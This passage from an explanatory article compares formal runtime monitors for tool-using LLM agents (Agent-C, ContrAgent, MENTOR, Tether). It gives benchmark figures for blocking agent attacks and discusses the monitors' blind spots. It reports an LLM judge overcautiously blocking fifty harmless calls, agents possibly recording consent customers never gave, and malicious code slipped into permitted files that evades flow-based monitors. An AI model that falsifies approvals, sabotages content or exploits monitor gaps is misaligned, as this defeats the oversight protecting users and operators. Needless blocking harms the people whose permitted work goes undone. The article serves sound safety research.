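Only the history distinguishes step 3 from step 1, as with the two identical calls to share a customer's data. The labels record that history however many intermediate copies the agent makes. A DFA could do the same for a fixed list of files, but with eight possible labels and 100 files it could need 8¹⁰⁰ states, whereas Tether stores 100 labels.

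Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties for sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start, and that it never leaves the local network. A language model may write the proofs, since Lean accepts only correct ones.

The proofs assume that Tether has correctly inferred actions such as "copy this file" from low-level events. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference by performing the same operations in many different ways and comparing the results. When it is unclear whether data has flowed from one place to another, Tether assumes that it has. For example, if a program reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label even if the contents are unrelated.

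The tests replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, to compare Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Auto Mode uses a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 5 in these tests. Each table cell gives the share of attacks blocked, then the share of harmless sessions wrongly blocked.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
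|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, standard settings | 86.9% / 35.3% | 97.9% / 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% / 14.7% | 98.6% / 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks, but the test included only sessions in which it could trace every action. Of its 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands that searched many files at once, because Tether treated every file they opened as read, including secret ones. Another 50 came from edits to protected files. The task had not requested these edits, and Sistla and colleagues consider the blocks justified.

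A recorded agent can't respond to a block, so the replay doesn't show how many tasks a live agent would complete under Tether. The tracing tool also slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

### The four systems side by side

| | Agent-C | ContrAgent | MENTOR | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule language | five predicates over calls, translated into first-order logic | contracts in LTLf | LTL on finite traces, plus conditions on arguments | rules about security labels |
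| Checker | Z3, no DFA | **DFA** | game graph that works like a DFA, plus Z3 | table of labels, no DFA |
| Source of facts | calls, earlier results, database | calls, results, counters, text patterns | calls, results, a language model's labels | system calls and network traffic |
| Neural labeller | none, but the agent reports approvals | none | **yes** | none |
| When the check runs | while the model writes a call | before a call, or on a finished trace | before a call and before the task ends | after a trial run, before the effects become permanent |
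| What is proved | sessions that end normally obey the rules | live checks and audits agree on safety rules | no guarantee that the rules match the manual | seven properties of the policy |
| Added delay | 44% per task with Qwen3-32B | far less than an LLM judge | negligible, according to its developers | considerable with the present tracing tool |

### How strong the evidence is

Agent-C's theorem predicts 100% conformance. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into rules themselves, and the conformance score seems to depend on the same rules. The score therefore confirms that the software works, but it can't show whether a rule was mistranslated.

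The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the English policy. They print one of these rules, about opening a customer's personal details, beside their handwritten version and call both correct. The handwritten rule requires the details to belong to the user found by the look-up. The generated rule, as printed, accepts any user ID once a look-up has succeeded, so an agent could identify Anna and then open Ben's details. In tests on ordinary shop tasks, the generated rules scored exactly as well as the handwritten ones, probably because no customer in those tasks asks for someone else's details.

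MENTOR's rules come from a loop in which language models write the formulas, invent test sessions, label them and settle disagreements. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this loop, so a misreading common to all the roles would go unnoticed. They also built MANTRA, their main benchmark. The AgentOrca results are stronger evidence, because another team wrote AgentOrca's manuals and the software that scores compliance. A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check the arguments of calls and so accepted some sessions that broke the rules. Anand and colleagues left it out of their main results.

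The attack labels used to test Tether come from the benchmarks, not from Tether itself. However, Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions and correcting the rules that performed badly. They used the same rules for all tasks and set the labels for each task without using information about the attacks. New sessions would still be a better test of both the attack and the false-alarm figures.

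An agent that refuses to do anything would score 100% on Agent-C's conformance measure and cause no harm, so the completion figures are needed to identify such an agent. Even with perfect conformance, the best agent completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. MENTOR's travel rules require the agent to make the booking that the employee asked for, so doing nothing violates them.

Some benchmarks don't test temporal rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a first-order temporal logic with time limits to two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The records largely lacked approvals, timestamps and state changes, so the temporal rules did little more than flag risky actions. Keyword matching would have produced the same verdicts, so a high score on such data is not evidence that a monitor can track the order of events.

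### Whether agents need a classifier

There is a good case for leaving neural classifiers out of these systems. Software can check from the record, without error, whether the agent identified a customer before opening an order. If every proposition can be checked this way, the probability of a labelling error is zero at each step, and the guarantees for perfect labels apply to every session. The verdicts are also reproducible, and no cleverly worded message can change them.

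Language-model judges did worse on such rules. One of them, DynaGuard, checks each call against the policy. Kamath and colleagues compared it with Agent-C on the shop tasks, using Qwen3-32B. With DynaGuard, conformance was 77.1% and the agent completed 9.6% of tasks, compared with 100% and 53.3% with Agent-C. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it wrongly judged that the agent needed the user's confirmation before doing anything.

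But the policies in these tests also contain conditions that tool calls don't settle, such as whether the customer agreed or whether the trip was urgent. A system without a classifier still has to interpret these conditions. In Agent-C, the supervised agent interprets the customer's reply. ContrAgent uses text patterns, and MENTOR uses a separate language model.

Tether leaves out questions about content. For example, an agent that puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. They suggest adding trusted classifiers for these cases, though the guarantees would then depend on the classifiers being right.

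Redesigned tools can reduce the number of such judgements. With the confirmation button described earlier, the consent rule needs a classifier only for *w*, because customers will still withdraw consent in the middle of a complaint. Employees will also still explain in their own words why a trip is urgent.

That classifier should be separate from the agent and read the customer's own messages, because an agent working to finish a task may record consent that the customer never gave. A company that already uses a tool like *action_confirmed* can measure how often this happens by having people read a few hundred of the customer replies that the agent recorded as approvals and count how many of those customers had agreed.
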